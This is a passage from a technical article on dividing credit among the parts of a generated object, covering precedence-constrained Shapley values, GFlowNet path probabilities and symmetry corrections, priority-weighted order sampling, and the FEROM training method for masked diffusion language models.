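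Algaba and colleagues compare such a case to manufacturing, where workers make a product that managers then sell. The product earns nothing until it is sold, so the precedence Shapley value gives the managers all the credit, although they would have nothing to sell without the workers.

The null player axiom gives no credit to a player that adds nothing in any valid order, so a precedence constraint can turn an essential part into a null player. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in the journal version of *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, criticise the axiom because it ignores the possibility that other players need the null player. Stern and Tettenhorst show how strong the effect can be in the glove game. If the owner of the left glove refuses to come first, that player's credit rises from 2/3 to 1 and the other two get nothing, even though the gloves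 and the price of a pair haven't changed.

Unequal weights for the valid orders can't solve this problem. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an axiom called maximal support. When a score is 1 only if all the steps in a reachable set have happened, the axiom allows credit only for steps that aren't prerequisites for others in the set. They prove that a rule satisfies this axiom and Weber's four conditions exactly when it averages over the valid orders with some probability distribution. A prerequisite can therefore earn credit for what it achieves when it arrives, as the scaffold did when it scored 1 alone, but not for what it makes possible later.

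Letting the builder start with any part helps when there are two parts, because the builder can then begin with the substituent and each part gets 1/2. It doesn't help in general. For example, suppose a score is 1 for ethanol and 0 for every smaller molecule along the way, so that only the last atom added gets credit. The middle carbon never comes last, because the two end atoms aren't bonded to each other. It therefore gets 0 in all four orders, and the end carbon and the oxygen get 1/2 each on average. In a ring of six carbons, any atom can come last, so each would get 1/6 of a similar score. Requiring the molecule to stay connected as it grows therefore makes an atom's credit depend on whether it is in a ring or in the middle of a chain.

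Whether this is acceptable depends on where the constraint comes from. In some cases the constraint is part of how the contributors are defined. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, divide the information that several inputs give about an output among all the sets of inputs. They want a pair's credit to measure only what it adds to the information from its two members, so the members have to come before the pair. Suppose the inputs are two independent fair bits and the output is 1 only when they differ. Neither input alone gives information about the output, so the pair should get the whole bit. The precedence Shapley value's preference for the last contributor is appropriate here because it gives the pair that credit.

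A chemist comparing substituents on the same scaffold can justify always placing the scaffold first when assigning credit, because every candidate shares the scaffold and the chemist wants to know what each substituent adds to it. A credit of 0 for the scaffold then means that it added nothing before the substituents were attached. It doesn't measure how much the molecule depends on the scaffold.

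The zero credit is an artefact when the ordering constraint comes only from the generator and the question is about the finished object. One test is to change the construction rules while keeping the object and its score fixed. In the short function from the first section, if both assignments must come before the return statement, the return statement gets all the credit for passing the tests and the assignments get none. If the builder can fill in the three lines in any order, each line gets 1/3. The function needs all three lines in either case, so the difference in credit reflects only the rules for writing it.

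The ordinary Shapley value needs scores for impossible objects, such as a substituent without a scaffold. A defender of the precedence Shapley value can reasonably object to those scores, but the permission value, from Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, gives prerequisites credit without them. It allows every order but ignores any part whose prerequisites are missing, so a substituent that arrives before the scaffold changes nothing until the scaffold joins it. In the binding example, each part gets 1/2. In the original scaffold example, A gets 3 and each substituent gets 1.5, the same as the ordinary Shapley value when all states without a scaffold are worth 0.

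*The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* describes the two methods as complementary interpretations of the constraints that lead to fundamentally different solutions. The permission value is also biased, because it gives a prerequisite an equal share in every dividend that depends on it. In a syntax tree, the step that expands the top node would get a share of everything the program does, even if every program in the language begins with that step. The choice between the two methods for explaining an object should depend on whether the person asking takes the prerequisites for granted.

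### Inert parts that shift credit

Adding a part that has no effect on the score can also change the average. In the original scaffold example, A comes first and B and C each get 2.5. Suppose we now attach a chain of eight inert atoms to B. The first atom must come after B, and each of the others must come after the one before it. C can join at any point after the scaffold.

C can now go in any of ten places among B and the eight inert atoms, and only one of them is before B. B therefore comes second of the two substituents in only one order out of ten, so its credit falls to $1 + 3 \times 1/10 = 1.3$, while C's rises to $1 + 3 \times 9/10 = 3.7$. The inert atoms get no credit. A chemist comparing the two molecules might conclude that lengthening B's chain had made C more important, although the scores show no such effect.

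Algaba and colleagues found this problem in a simpler form. Two parts are both needed for a score of 1, and each gets 1/2. If an irrelevant part is added that must come after one of them, that one's share falls to 1/3 and the other's rises to 2/3. A long enough chain of irrelevant parts can push the first share arbitrarily close to 0. The ordinary Shapley value doesn't have this problem, because adding an irrelevant part that can go anywhere leaves every relative order of the other parts equally common.

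Their solution is to divide each dividend using only the valid orders of the parts that share it, ignoring the rest of the object. For the dividend of A, B and C, B and C each come last in half of those orders, so both keep their 2.5 however long the inert chain is. Algaba and colleagues compare the methods on four tasks, where the score is 1 once tasks 1, 2 and 4 are complete. Task 1 must come before task 3, and task 2 before tasks 3 and 4.

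| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, all orders allowed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Precedence Shapley value | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Orders counted within each set | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Task 3 has no effect on the score, and counting orders within each set removes its influence on the other tasks' credit. Task 2 still gets no credit, because task 4 always comes after it. Algaba and colleagues also define a wider family of rules that can use other measures of a task's position to divide each dividend. Some of these rules give credit to prerequisites. The family replaces the null player axiom with a weaker one that requires zero credit for a task only if it and everything that must come after it add nothing.

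### An average that matches no construction

In the original example, every construction gives B a credit of either 1 or 4, and the average is 2.5. One could object that averaging replaces two true statements about the molecule with a number that is not B's credit in any construction.

B's average credit of 2.5 is its expected credit when one of the valid orders is picked at random. It also equals the 1 that B adds to the bare scaffold plus half of the extra 3 that comes from having both substituents. Both the 1 and the 3 are differences between the scores of real molecules, and neither depends on a particular run. The only convention is splitting the 3 equally between the two substituents, and symmetry gives a reason for doing so.

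This reply defends the average as a way to share out the score, but it doesn't make the average a good predictor of how the score changes when someone changes the molecule. Suppose that in a second molecule A is worth 1, B and C are worth 2.5 each, and nothing interacts. Its average credits are the same as the original's, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, but removing B lowers the score by 2.5 in the second molecule and by 4 in the original. A chemist deciding which part to remove needs each part's marginal contribution at the finished molecule, which can differ from its average credit.

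The average also describes a single run poorly. If a model built the original molecule in the order A, B, C, adding B raised the score by 1 in that run, rather than the average of 2.5. Reporting the range from 1 to 4 alongside the average would at least show that B's effect depends on C.

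## Which orders to average over, and how to sample them

Averaging removes the need to pick one order, but it requires a probability for each order. The previous section mostly gave every valid order the same probability, which is also a choice. Weber's axioms don't determine which probabilities to use, because every distribution over orders satisfies them.

### Three steps and four distributions

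The smallest example has three steps. Step a must come before step b, and step c can come at any time, so the valid orders are abc, acb and cab. Suppose the score is 1 once all three steps have happened and 0 before that. Whichever step comes last gets all the credit. Step a never comes last, so it always gets 0, and the way we average over the orders affects only how credit is split between b and c.

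Faigle and Kern's precedence Shapley value gives every valid order equal weight. Since c comes last in one of the three valid orders, it gets a credit of 1/3.

Uniform undoing, the backward policy used for ethanol in the first section, starts from the finished object and gives every possible last step the same probability. Here the last step can be b or c. Undoing c leaves a and b, which could only have been added in that order. Undoing b leaves a and c, either of which can be undone next. The order abc therefore has probability 1/2, and acb and cab have 1/4 each, so c gets 1/2.

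A third source of probabilities is the model that built the object. The probability of a path $\tau$ given the object $x$ is

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \frac{P_F(\tau)}{P(x)},$$

where $P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the model follows the path and $P(x)$ is the probability that it produces the object by any path. For example, a model might choose at random among the steps that the rules currently allow. It starts with c half the time and must then continue with a and b, so cab has probability 1/2 and c gets only 1/4.

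Finally, a researcher can give each step a priority weight, where a higher weight makes the step more likely to come late. In the last row of the table, c has twice the weight of the other steps, under a formula explained below.

| Order distribution | abc | acb | cab | Credit of b | Credit of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every order | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Uniform undoing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
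| Model that picks any allowed step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Priority weights, c doubled | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The choice matters more for larger objects. In the previous section, attaching a chain of eight inert atoms to substituent B lowered B's credit from 2.5 to 1.3 under equal weighting. Uniform undoing lowers it further, to about 1.01, because B comes off before C only if the process picks B's side of the molecule nine times in a row, which has a probability of 1/512.

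A model that picks any allowed step would leave B at 2.5, because B and C both become available as soon as the scaffold is in place. But it would have the same weakness if the inert atoms instead formed a linker between the scaffold and C. It would then add B before C in 511 constructions out of 512.

### Path counts and maximum entropy

Uniform undoing samples the order abc too often because it gives the two ways of undoing the last step equal probability, even though only one path leads to the state with a and b and two lead to the state with a and c. Correcting for this requires counting the paths to each state.

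Let $n(s)$ be the number of paths from the empty state to state $s$. Every path to a state $s'$ arrives through one of its parents, so

$$n(s') = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{parents of } s'} n(s), \qquad n(s_0) = 1.$$

For all paths to $s'$ to be equally likely, the undoing rule must choose each parent in proportion to the number of paths that come through it:

$$P_B(s \mid s') = \frac{n(s)}{n(s')}.$$

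Multiplying these probabilities along a complete path cancels every intermediate count:

$$\frac{n(s_0)}{n(s_1)} \cdot \frac{n(s_1)}{n(s_2)} \cdots \frac{n(s_{T-1})}{n(x)} = \frac{1}{n(x)}.$$

In the three-step example, the rule undoes c with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, and each order then has probability 1/3.

*Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule and shows that it gives a GFlowNet the highest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its paths are. The entropy of a path is the entropy of the finished object plus the average entropy of the path once the object is known. The reward fixes the first part, and the second is highest when all paths to an object are equally likely. In the three-step example, this maximum is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, compared with 1.5 bits for uniform undoing. A maximum-entropy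 GFlowNet is therefore equally likely to build an object in any of its possible orders, as equal weighting assumes.

The original proof that uniform undoing has this property covers only problems in which each action fills one blank with a value, as Mohammadpour's team points out. There, every state with $k$ filled blanks can be reached by $k!$ paths, so all the parents of a state have the same count and the two rules agree. This applies to the fourteen blanks in the short function, but not to growing molecules or syntax trees in general. Researchers had earlier believed that the property held more generally. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) repeats that claim from a 2022 paper.

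The recursion for $n(s)$ needs one table entry per state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Some structures have a simple formula, such as $2^{k-1}$ paths for a string of length $k$ that grows from either end. Mohammadpour and colleagues could calculate the counts for molecules assembled as trees of fragments. For a task that builds small molecules atom by atom, the calculation took too much computation, so they trained a network to predict $\log n(s)$.

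On a small version of the fragment task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.09 between models trained with exact counts and those trained with learned counts. It was 0.45 between models trained with exact counts and those trained with uniform undoing. The learned counts were therefore a good substitute for exact counts there, but nobody could check them against exact counts in the atom-by-atom task.

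### Orders that a model prefers

The model's own probabilities over orders often depend on a choice someone made in training, so using them may not avoid an arbitrary choice. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) explains that a GFlowNet's target is a distribution over outcomes only, which doesn't determine how the model should reach them. In *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) describe how the reward and a fixed backward policy together determine one distribution over paths, which exactly one forward policy produces. If a developer chose uniform undoing as the backward policy because it was easy to program, a perfectly trained model would build the three-step object in the order abc half the time.

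Many GFlowNets learn the backward policy along with the forward one. Many pairs of policies then fit the same reward, so two models trained for the same task can assign different probabilities to the same construction orders. In the comparison by Mohammadpour's team, separate runs differed by 0.32 with a learned backward policy, 0.08 with uniform undoing, and 0.05 with exact path counts.

Some methods deliberately change these preferences. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets*, consider an object with a reward of 1 and three paths, and another with a reward of 1/2 and one path. Suppose training has included one path to each. If the backward policy splits the first object's reward evenly, its observed path gets only 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the other object's path, so the model can favour the worse object. Their method shifts the backward policy's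 probability onto the observed paths. This doesn't change the target distribution over objects, and in their experiments it helped the model find high-reward objects. But for the three-step object, c would get all the credit if training had included only abc, and none if it had included only cab.

Such accidents of training belong in a process-level explanation rather than an object-level one, because retraining the model could change the credit without changing the object or its score.

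Relying on the paths a model happens to take may also give too little credit to the parts of an object most responsible for its reward. Shen and colleagues found that common training methods do this when those parts never appear together as a state on the sampled path. A broad average reduces the problem because it includes more of the object's possible partial states.

Someone who wants the model's own orders has to sample them for one particular object, and running the model until it produces that object again could take far too long. If the GFlowNet satisfies its training condition, its backward policy gives the right probabilities directly. For imperfectly trained models, *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful approximation, which is to train the backward policy to give high probability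 to the paths that the forward policy takes.

Importance sampling also works with an untrained backward policy $q$. A researcher draws paths from $q$, gives each the weight $P_F(\tau)/q(\tau \mid x)$, and divides the weighted sum of credits by the sum of the weights. Kim and colleagues used similar weights to estimate how likely a model was to produce an object. Their estimates were less accurate for graphs with more edges, which have many more paths. If a few paths have very large weights, they dominate the average and make it unreliable.

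### Symmetry and duplicate orders

Giving every order equal weight also requires a rule for which orders count as different. Propane has three carbon atoms in a chain. If the atoms have labels 1, 2 and 3 along the chain and the molecule must stay connected, there are four orders: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1. Without labels, there is only one sequence of states, from methane to ethane to propane.

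The labels can change credit even when the finished molecule has no symmetry of its own. Ethanol has four atom orders but only three paths through its states, because the two orders that pass through ethane visit the same states. If ethanol scores 1 and everything smaller scores 0, the last atom added gets all the credit. The oxygen comes last in both orders that pass through ethane, so its average credit is 1/2 if the four atom orders have equal weight and 1/3 if the three paths do.

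Atom orders are the better choice for an explanation that divides credit among atoms, because each atom is a separate contributor even when two of them occupy equivalent positions. Merging the orders would give the oxygen less credit only because the two carbons of ethane are equivalent.

Path counts still work if they count actions rather than states. A builder can add the oxygen to either carbon of ethane, so the recursion counts that transition twice and gives four paths to ethanol. For propane it gives two, because turning the chain around leaves the molecule unchanged. In general, the number of atom orders is the number of action sequences times the number of symmetries of the finished molecule. This factor is the same for every action sequence leading to the molecule, so it cancels out of the average.

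GFlowNets need more care with symmetry because their training conditions compare forward and backward probabilities. In an example from *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024), three equivalent actions lead from one graph to the next, but only one action leads back. Training that treats the three actions as leading to different states makes the forward flow three times too large.

Kim's team proved that the number of equivalent forward actions, divided by the number of equivalent backward actions, equals

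$$\frac{|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|}{|\mathrm{Aut}(G')|},$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the graphs before and after the step, and $|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|$ is the number of symmetries of $G$. The intermediate terms cancel along a path. For generators that add one atom at a time, multiplying the reward by the number of symmetries of the finished graph therefore corrects the whole path.

They tested this on the 112 connected graphs with six nodes, giving each graph a reward of 1. The corrected model learned a total reward of 112, while the uncorrected one learned 26,706. There are 26,704 connected graphs on six labelled nodes, almost exactly the uncorrected total, so the uncorrected model was in effect counting each labelled version separately.

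In fragment-based generation, the error favours symmetric fragments. A sample of 5,000 molecules from an uncorrected model contained 5,220 cyclohexane fragments, compared with 1,042 after correction. In atom-by-atom generation, the error changes how often a model makes an object, but not the relative frequency of the action sequences that lead to it, provided training otherwise succeeds. Sampling atom orders directly, as the pseudocode below does, requires no correction.

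### Priority weights and sensitivity

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value, from Lee and colleagues, lets a researcher favour some linear extensions over others. Each step $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. For an order $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$, let $S_t$ be the set of its first $t$ steps, and let $M(S_t)$ be the steps in that set that no other step in the set depends on. These are the steps that could have come last. The probability of the order is

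$$p(\pi) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M(S_t)|}{\sum_{k \in M(S_t)} \lambda_k}.$$

Without the factor $|M(S_t)|$, this formula describes undoing steps at random in proportion to their weights. Equal weights would then give uniform undoing, which makes some orders more likely than others. The factor cancels that bias, so equal weights make every linear extension equally likely. Each step's value is then its precedence Shapley value.

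If c has weight $\lambda$ in the three-step example and the other steps have weight 1, c's credit is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 2}.$$

This gives c a credit of 1/3 when the weights are equal and 1/2 when c's weight is 2. A very large weight pushes c towards the end of the order and its credit towards 1, and a very small weight pushes it towards the beginning and its credit towards 0.

Lee's team recommends a test they call *priority sweeping*, which varies one weight in this way while holding the others fixed. The test shows how much a contributor's credit depends on when it usually arrives. In the scaffold example, sweeping B's weight moves B's credit across the whole range from 1 to 4.

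The team first tested the method on data valuation, which divides a classifier's accuracy among its training examples. Eight providers each supplied 100 images. One held the original images, and the others altered them, imitated them with generative models or copied them. One copier also mislabeled its images. Each derived image had to come after its source. The ordinary Shapley value gave too much credit to the copier with correct labels, while an equal-weight average over linear extensions could give it a negative value. Raising the weights of the altered and copied images reduced their credit further.

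The weights reflected the team's prior belief about which data would be useful. The further reduction therefore shows that the weights work as intended, but is not independent evidence that the copies are worthless.

A second experiment divided an income predictor's performance among twelve census features. The credits changed noticeably when the team replaced a simple rule, which put four demographic features first, with a more detailed set of precedence constraints. In the priority sweep, age, sex and race lost credit when they came later, while occupation and native country gained. The credit for marital status hardly changed.

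The team also added and removed single constraints. Most of these changes shifted the credits by less than 5 percent overall, but a few had a much larger effect. Neither experiment involved a generated object, but the same test would show which construction rules most affect the explanation of a molecule or program.

### Drawing orders without listing them

Listing every valid order is practical only for small objects. In 1991 Brightwell and Winkler proved that even counting the valid orders, called linear extensions, is #P-complete. It is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method does it efficiently in every case.

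Trees are an exception. If every step except the first has exactly one direct prerequisite, the number of linear extensions is

$$\frac{n!}{\prod_i h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the number of steps in the branch that starts at step $i$, including $i$ itself. For the seven-step construction of the short function's body, this gives $7!/(7 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2) = 90$, as before. To draw one of these orders with equal probability, a program can choose each next step from those available in proportion to $h_i$. The same method works for a molecule without rings, once someone has fixed the starting atom.

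In the three-step example, a's branch has two steps and c's has one. The program should therefore choose a first with probability 2/3, so that each of the three orders has probability 1/3.

For more general constraints, Lee's team uses a random walk through the valid orders. It starts with any valid order, repeatedly picks two neighbouring steps, and swaps them if the constraints allow it. The walk can reach every valid order through these swaps, as an earlier section showed.

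To obtain unequal probabilities, the walk uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts some swaps and rejects others. If $S_t$ and $S'_t$ are the sets of the first $t$ steps before and after a swap at positions $t$ and $t+1$, the walk accepts the swap with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{average weight in } M(S_t)}{\text{average weight in } M(S'_t)}.$$

$r$ depends only on these two sets, so the program doesn't have to recalculate the probability of the whole order. With equal weights, $r$ is always 1 and the walk accepts every valid swap.

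The following pseudocode averages step credit over sampled orders:

```
order  = any valid order of the n steps
credit = 0 for every step

make B swap attempts, so that the starting order stops mattering

repeat m times:
    make K swap attempts
    state = empty
    for each step i in order:
        credit[i] = credit[i] + v(state + i) - v(state)
        state = state + i

return credit[i] / m for every step i

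swap attempt:
    with probability 1/2, do nothing
    otherwise:
        pick a position t from 1 to n-1 at random
        if swapping steps t and t+1 gives a valid order:
            swap them with probability min(1, r)
```

Without the option to do nothing, sampling could miss half the orders. If there are no constraints and every swap succeeds, the walk alternates between orders that take an even number of swaps to reach and orders that take an odd number. Sampling after every thousandth swap would then return only the even ones.

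With $r = 1$, the procedure also works for molecules that grow from any starting atom, because valid swaps connect those orders too. To use uniform undoing instead, a program would replace the swap attempts with a fresh run of the undoing process, which needs no starting order.

### The error and cost of the average

The walk needs enough swaps to move away from its starting order. For equal weights, the theoretical worst case is about $0.4\,n^3 \ln n$ swaps, or roughly 200,000 for an object with 50 steps. Lee's team measured the number of swaps needed for random sets of constraints on up to 25 contributors and found that it grew roughly as $n^2$. Unequal weights made little difference. The team's criterion was fairly loose, requiring only that the probability of one contributor preceding another be within 0.25 of the correct value for every pair. They tested only precedence constraints,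 so the results may not apply to molecules that can grow from any atom.

Swaps are cheap because they don't require the value of any partial object. The cost usually comes from calculating $v$ along each sampled order. If the $m$ sampled orders are independent, the standard error of a step's average credit is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the step's credit across orders. In the scaffold example, B gets 1 or 4 with equal probability, so $\sigma_B$ is 1.5. An average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.15, and halving it takes 400 orders. If a step's credit always lies within a range of width $R$, then $\sigma_i$ is at most $R/2$, however many valid orders there are. Too few swaps between samples make neighbouring samples similar, and the true error is then larger than the formula suggests.

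The estimated credits sum exactly to the total for any number of sampled orders, because the credits in each order do. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that enough orders were sampled.

Lee's team tested the accuracy of sampling on artificial scores with known answers. A few hundred orders gave a small relative error, even with several thousand contributors. They also tried fitting a simpler function to the score, with a fixed worth for each contributor and an interaction for each pair. The credits for this function can be calculated from how often one contributor precedes another, so sampling only has to estimate the credit for the rest of the score. This reduced the error for up to about 500 contributors, but with 2,048 the fitting could take tens of gigabytes of memory.

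For a molecule with 40 construction steps, averaging over 400 orders requires values for up to 15,600 intermediate states. Storing these values avoids recomputing them when orders share states. A property predictor can calculate that many values quickly. If each value is instead an expected reward estimated from four sampled completions, the same average could require more than 60,000 completions to explain one molecule.

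## Averaging over reveal orders in masked diffusion language models

Averaging over orders inside a working generator is most developed in masked diffusion language models. *FEROM* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model by averaging its updates over the reveal orders that could have produced each text. The name stands for Frontier Endogenous Reveal-Order Marginal Policy Optimization. "Endogenous" means that the model's own predictions determine the order, so FEROM weights the orders by the model's probabilities rather than equally.

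### A reward for the text, an update for the path

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The score measures a property of the finished text, such as whether the final answer is correct or how many tests a function passes. It does not depend on the order in which the model filled in the blanks.

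An autoregressive model can write a text in only one order, so making the text more probable is the same as making its path more probable. A masked diffusion model can often reach the same text by many paths, and the simplest update raises the probability of the one it happened to take. If the model filled in a function's return line before the assignments and the function passed its tests, the update also reinforces that order. These effects cancel out over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

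### The joint probability of a text and its order

FEROM is designed for the decoder of LLaDA, an open masked diffusion model. At each step, the decoder draws a candidate token for every blank. It keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, which is the probability the model gave that token, and blanks the others again. For a text $x$ and a reveal order $\sigma$, the joint probability is

$$P(x, \sigma) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p\left(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid S_{t-1}\right)\, r\left(\sigma(t) \mid S_{t-1}\right).$$

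$S_{t-1}$ is the set of positions already revealed, with their tokens from $x$. The factor $p$ is the probability of drawing the right token for the next position, and $r$ is the probability that this token is then chosen over the candidates for all the other blanks.

Suppose a model has two blanks to fill. It gives the left blank *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with 0.4, and the right blank *c* with 0.9 and *d* with 0.1. If *a* is already in place, *c* is certain. If *c* is already in place, *a* has probability 2/3. The text *ac* can then arise in two ways:

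| Order | Draw the first token | It beats the other candidate | Draw the second token | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| right, left | 0.9 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.60 |

The left token *a* beats only *d*, while *c* beats either left token. The decoder writes *ac* with total probability 0.66, and in 10/11 of those cases it writes the right token first.

These predictions all fit one joint distribution, in which *ac* has probability 0.6. The decoder produces *ac* slightly more often than that because the unlikely token *d* is never selected in the first comparison, so the model gets another chance to draw *c*. The rule for choosing positions can therefore change which texts a model writes, even if its predictions are coherent.

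### Why averaging helps

Let $\pi(x)$ be the total probability of a text, the sum of $P(x,\sigma)$ over all orders. An update needs the gradient of $\log \pi(x)$, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the text more probable. Su and colleagues start from a standard identity:

$$\nabla \log \pi(x) = \frac{\sum_\sigma \nabla P(x,\sigma)}{\pi(x)} = \sum_\sigma \frac{P(x,\sigma)}{\pi(x)}\, \nabla \log P(x,\sigma).$$

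The fraction in the last sum is $P(\sigma \mid x)$, the probability that the model used order $\sigma$, given that it wrote $x$. The gradient for the text is therefore the average of the gradients for its paths, weighted by these probabilities.

Let $g_{\text{path}}$ be the reward times the gradient for one sampled path, and $g_{\text{avg}}$ the reward times the average gradient. The reward is the same for every order, so $g_{\text{avg}}$ is the mean of $g_{\text{path}}$ once the text is known. Both have the same expected value, which is the correct gradient of the expected reward. In any direction of the parameter space, the law of total variance gives

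$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{path}}) = \mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{avg}}) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{path}} \mid x)\right].$$

The last term can't be negative, so averaging can't increase the variance. The two variances are equal only if all the orders that lead to a text give the same value of $g_{\text{path}}$.

In the two-blank example, suppose that *ac* earns a reward of 1 and that, for one parameter, the gradient is 12 when the left blank is revealed first and 1 when the right blank is revealed first. An update from a single path uses 12 in one case out of 11 and 1 in the rest, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 10. The averaged update uses 2 every time. Averaging removes only the noise that comes from the order, so differences between texts still add noise.

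### The graph of revealed sets

A text with ten blanks has 3,628,800 reveal orders but only 1,024 sets of revealed positions. Su and colleagues treat these sets as the states of a graph and each reveal as an edge. Different orders can share an edge. Suppose the model wrote a text with three blanks by one of these paths, with the probabilities shown:

```
1/2:  {} → {1} → {1,2} → {1,2,3}
1/4:  {} → {2} → {1,2} → {1,2,3}
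1/4:  {} → {2} → {2,3} → {1,2,3}
```

The first two paths both reveal position 3 after positions 1 and 2, so the model used that edge with probability 3/4. This probability is the *posterior edge occupancy*, written $\mu(S,i)$ for the edge that reveals position $i$ from state $S$. The gradient for the text is then a sum over edges:

$$\nabla \log \pi(x) = \sum_{(S,i)} \mu(S,i)\, \nabla\left[\log p(x_i \mid S) + \log r(i \mid S)\right].$$

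Calculating the occupancies resembles counting paths in a GFlowNet, with probabilities in place of counts. Let $Z(S)$ be the probability that the decoder completes the text from state $S$. It equals 1 for the finished text, and for earlier states

$$Z(S) = \sum_i p(x_i \mid S)\, r(i \mid S)\, Z(S+i).$$

Among the runs that produce the text and pass through $S$, the share that reveal $i$ next is $p(x_i \mid S)\,r(i \mid S)\,Z(S+i)/Z(S)$. In the two-blank example, the share that start on the left is $0.06 \times 1/0.66 = 1/11$, as before.

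Calculating the factor $r$ takes little compute because it needs no further runs of the network. For each competing blank, a program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would lose the comparison, then multiplies these sums together. But finding the exact occupancies requires running the network on every state, and even one of LLaDA's 32-token blocks has $2^{32}$ states, more than four billion.

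### Averaging on a budget

FEROM therefore examines only a few states, using a procedure called Frontier Reveal Marginalization. At each state, it runs the network, calculates $p \times r$ for every blank, and scales these products to sum to 1. The results estimate the probability that the model revealed each position next. The estimate leaves out how likely the rest of the text is after each choice. In the two-blank example, it gives the left position a probability of $0.06/0.96 = 1/16$ instead of 1/11, because it does not account for *c* being certain after *a*.

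To save evaluations, the procedure reveals many positions at once. It picks a leading position and adds others that the decoder would probably have ranked next, then scores all their tokens from the same state. Two evaluations can cover a block of 32 tokens in two batches of 16. If other leading positions also have substantial probability and the budget allows, the procedure splits the path in two and divides the weight and the remaining evaluations between the branches. The result is a weighted score for the text:

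$$\hat L(x) = \sum_{e} \hat\mu_e \sum_{i \in B_e} \log p(x_i \mid S_e),$$

where $B_e$ is a batch of positions revealed from state $S_e$ and $\hat\mu_e$ is its estimated weight. The update changes the token probabilities while holding the weights fixed.

This score omits the gradient of $r$, so it wouldn't give the full gradient even if the occupancies were exact. Su and colleagues state that their variance theorem applies only to exact averages of complete gradients. The theorem motivates the practical method but doesn't guarantee that the method reduces variance.

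### Results on mathematics and code

Su and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters, by adjusting a small set of added weights. They tested it on school and competition mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500, respectively) and short Python tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for responses of up to 256 tokens, the length used in training. ESPO, GDPO and SPG are earlier reinforcement learning methods that estimate a text's probability from randomly masked copies of it.

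| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before this training | 76.7 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| ESPO | 82.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 44.6 |
| GDPO | 82.8 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 50.6 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | – | – |
| FEROM | 85.7 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 44.0 |

FEROM did best on MATH-500 and HumanEval and came close to SPG on GSM8K, but it was 6.6 points behind GDPO on MBPP. With responses of up to 512 tokens, the model's MBPP score fell from 40.4 before FEROM training to 39.2 after it. Su and colleagues suggest that choosing positions by confidence produces too little variety among the high-scoring programs, but they haven't tested this explanation.

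The scores for the other methods come from their own papers, and Su and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The lead over ESPO on HumanEval is about seven of 164 problems.

The mathematics results also provide little evidence about combining orders, because FEROM followed only one path through each block in that training. Its rules for splitting a path require at least three evaluations per block, and it used two. It chose a new path for each block instead of reusing the one that had generated the text. The training on code allowed 16 evaluations per block, enough for several branches.

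### Comparisons with a single path

Two further experiments test the averaging more directly. The first measured how closely different estimates match the exact gradient, without training the model. Su and colleagues used 56 partly written blocks of code, each with 16 blanks. A block has about 21 trillion reveal orders but only 65,536 states, so they could calculate the exact average.

With few evaluations, the main benefit came from revealing tokens in batches, which covered the whole block instead of only its first few steps. Random masks gave less accurate gradient directions. A left-to-right order did better than random masks but usually worse than a path drawn from the model's own probabilities. With more evaluations, branching beat a single path, and with the most evaluations it also beat two independent paths. One path often captured much of the gradient because the model strongly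 favoured one order. The comparison somewhat favours FEROM, because the team tuned its settings on the same 56 cases.

The second experiment trained the model on code with only two prompts per update, which makes the updates noisy. FEROM earned higher rewards in training and on new problems than a version that revealed the same kind of batches but never branched. This is the clearest evidence that combining orders helps, but the test was limited. Each block could branch into only two paths, and at most a quarter of the evaluations could go to the secondary path.

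The team also tried including the order's probability in the score. With a single sampled path, training on token probabilities alone remained stable, but adding the gradient of $r$ made performance collapse early, so FEROM leaves it out. The test doesn't show whether a full average over orders would also collapse if it included $r$.

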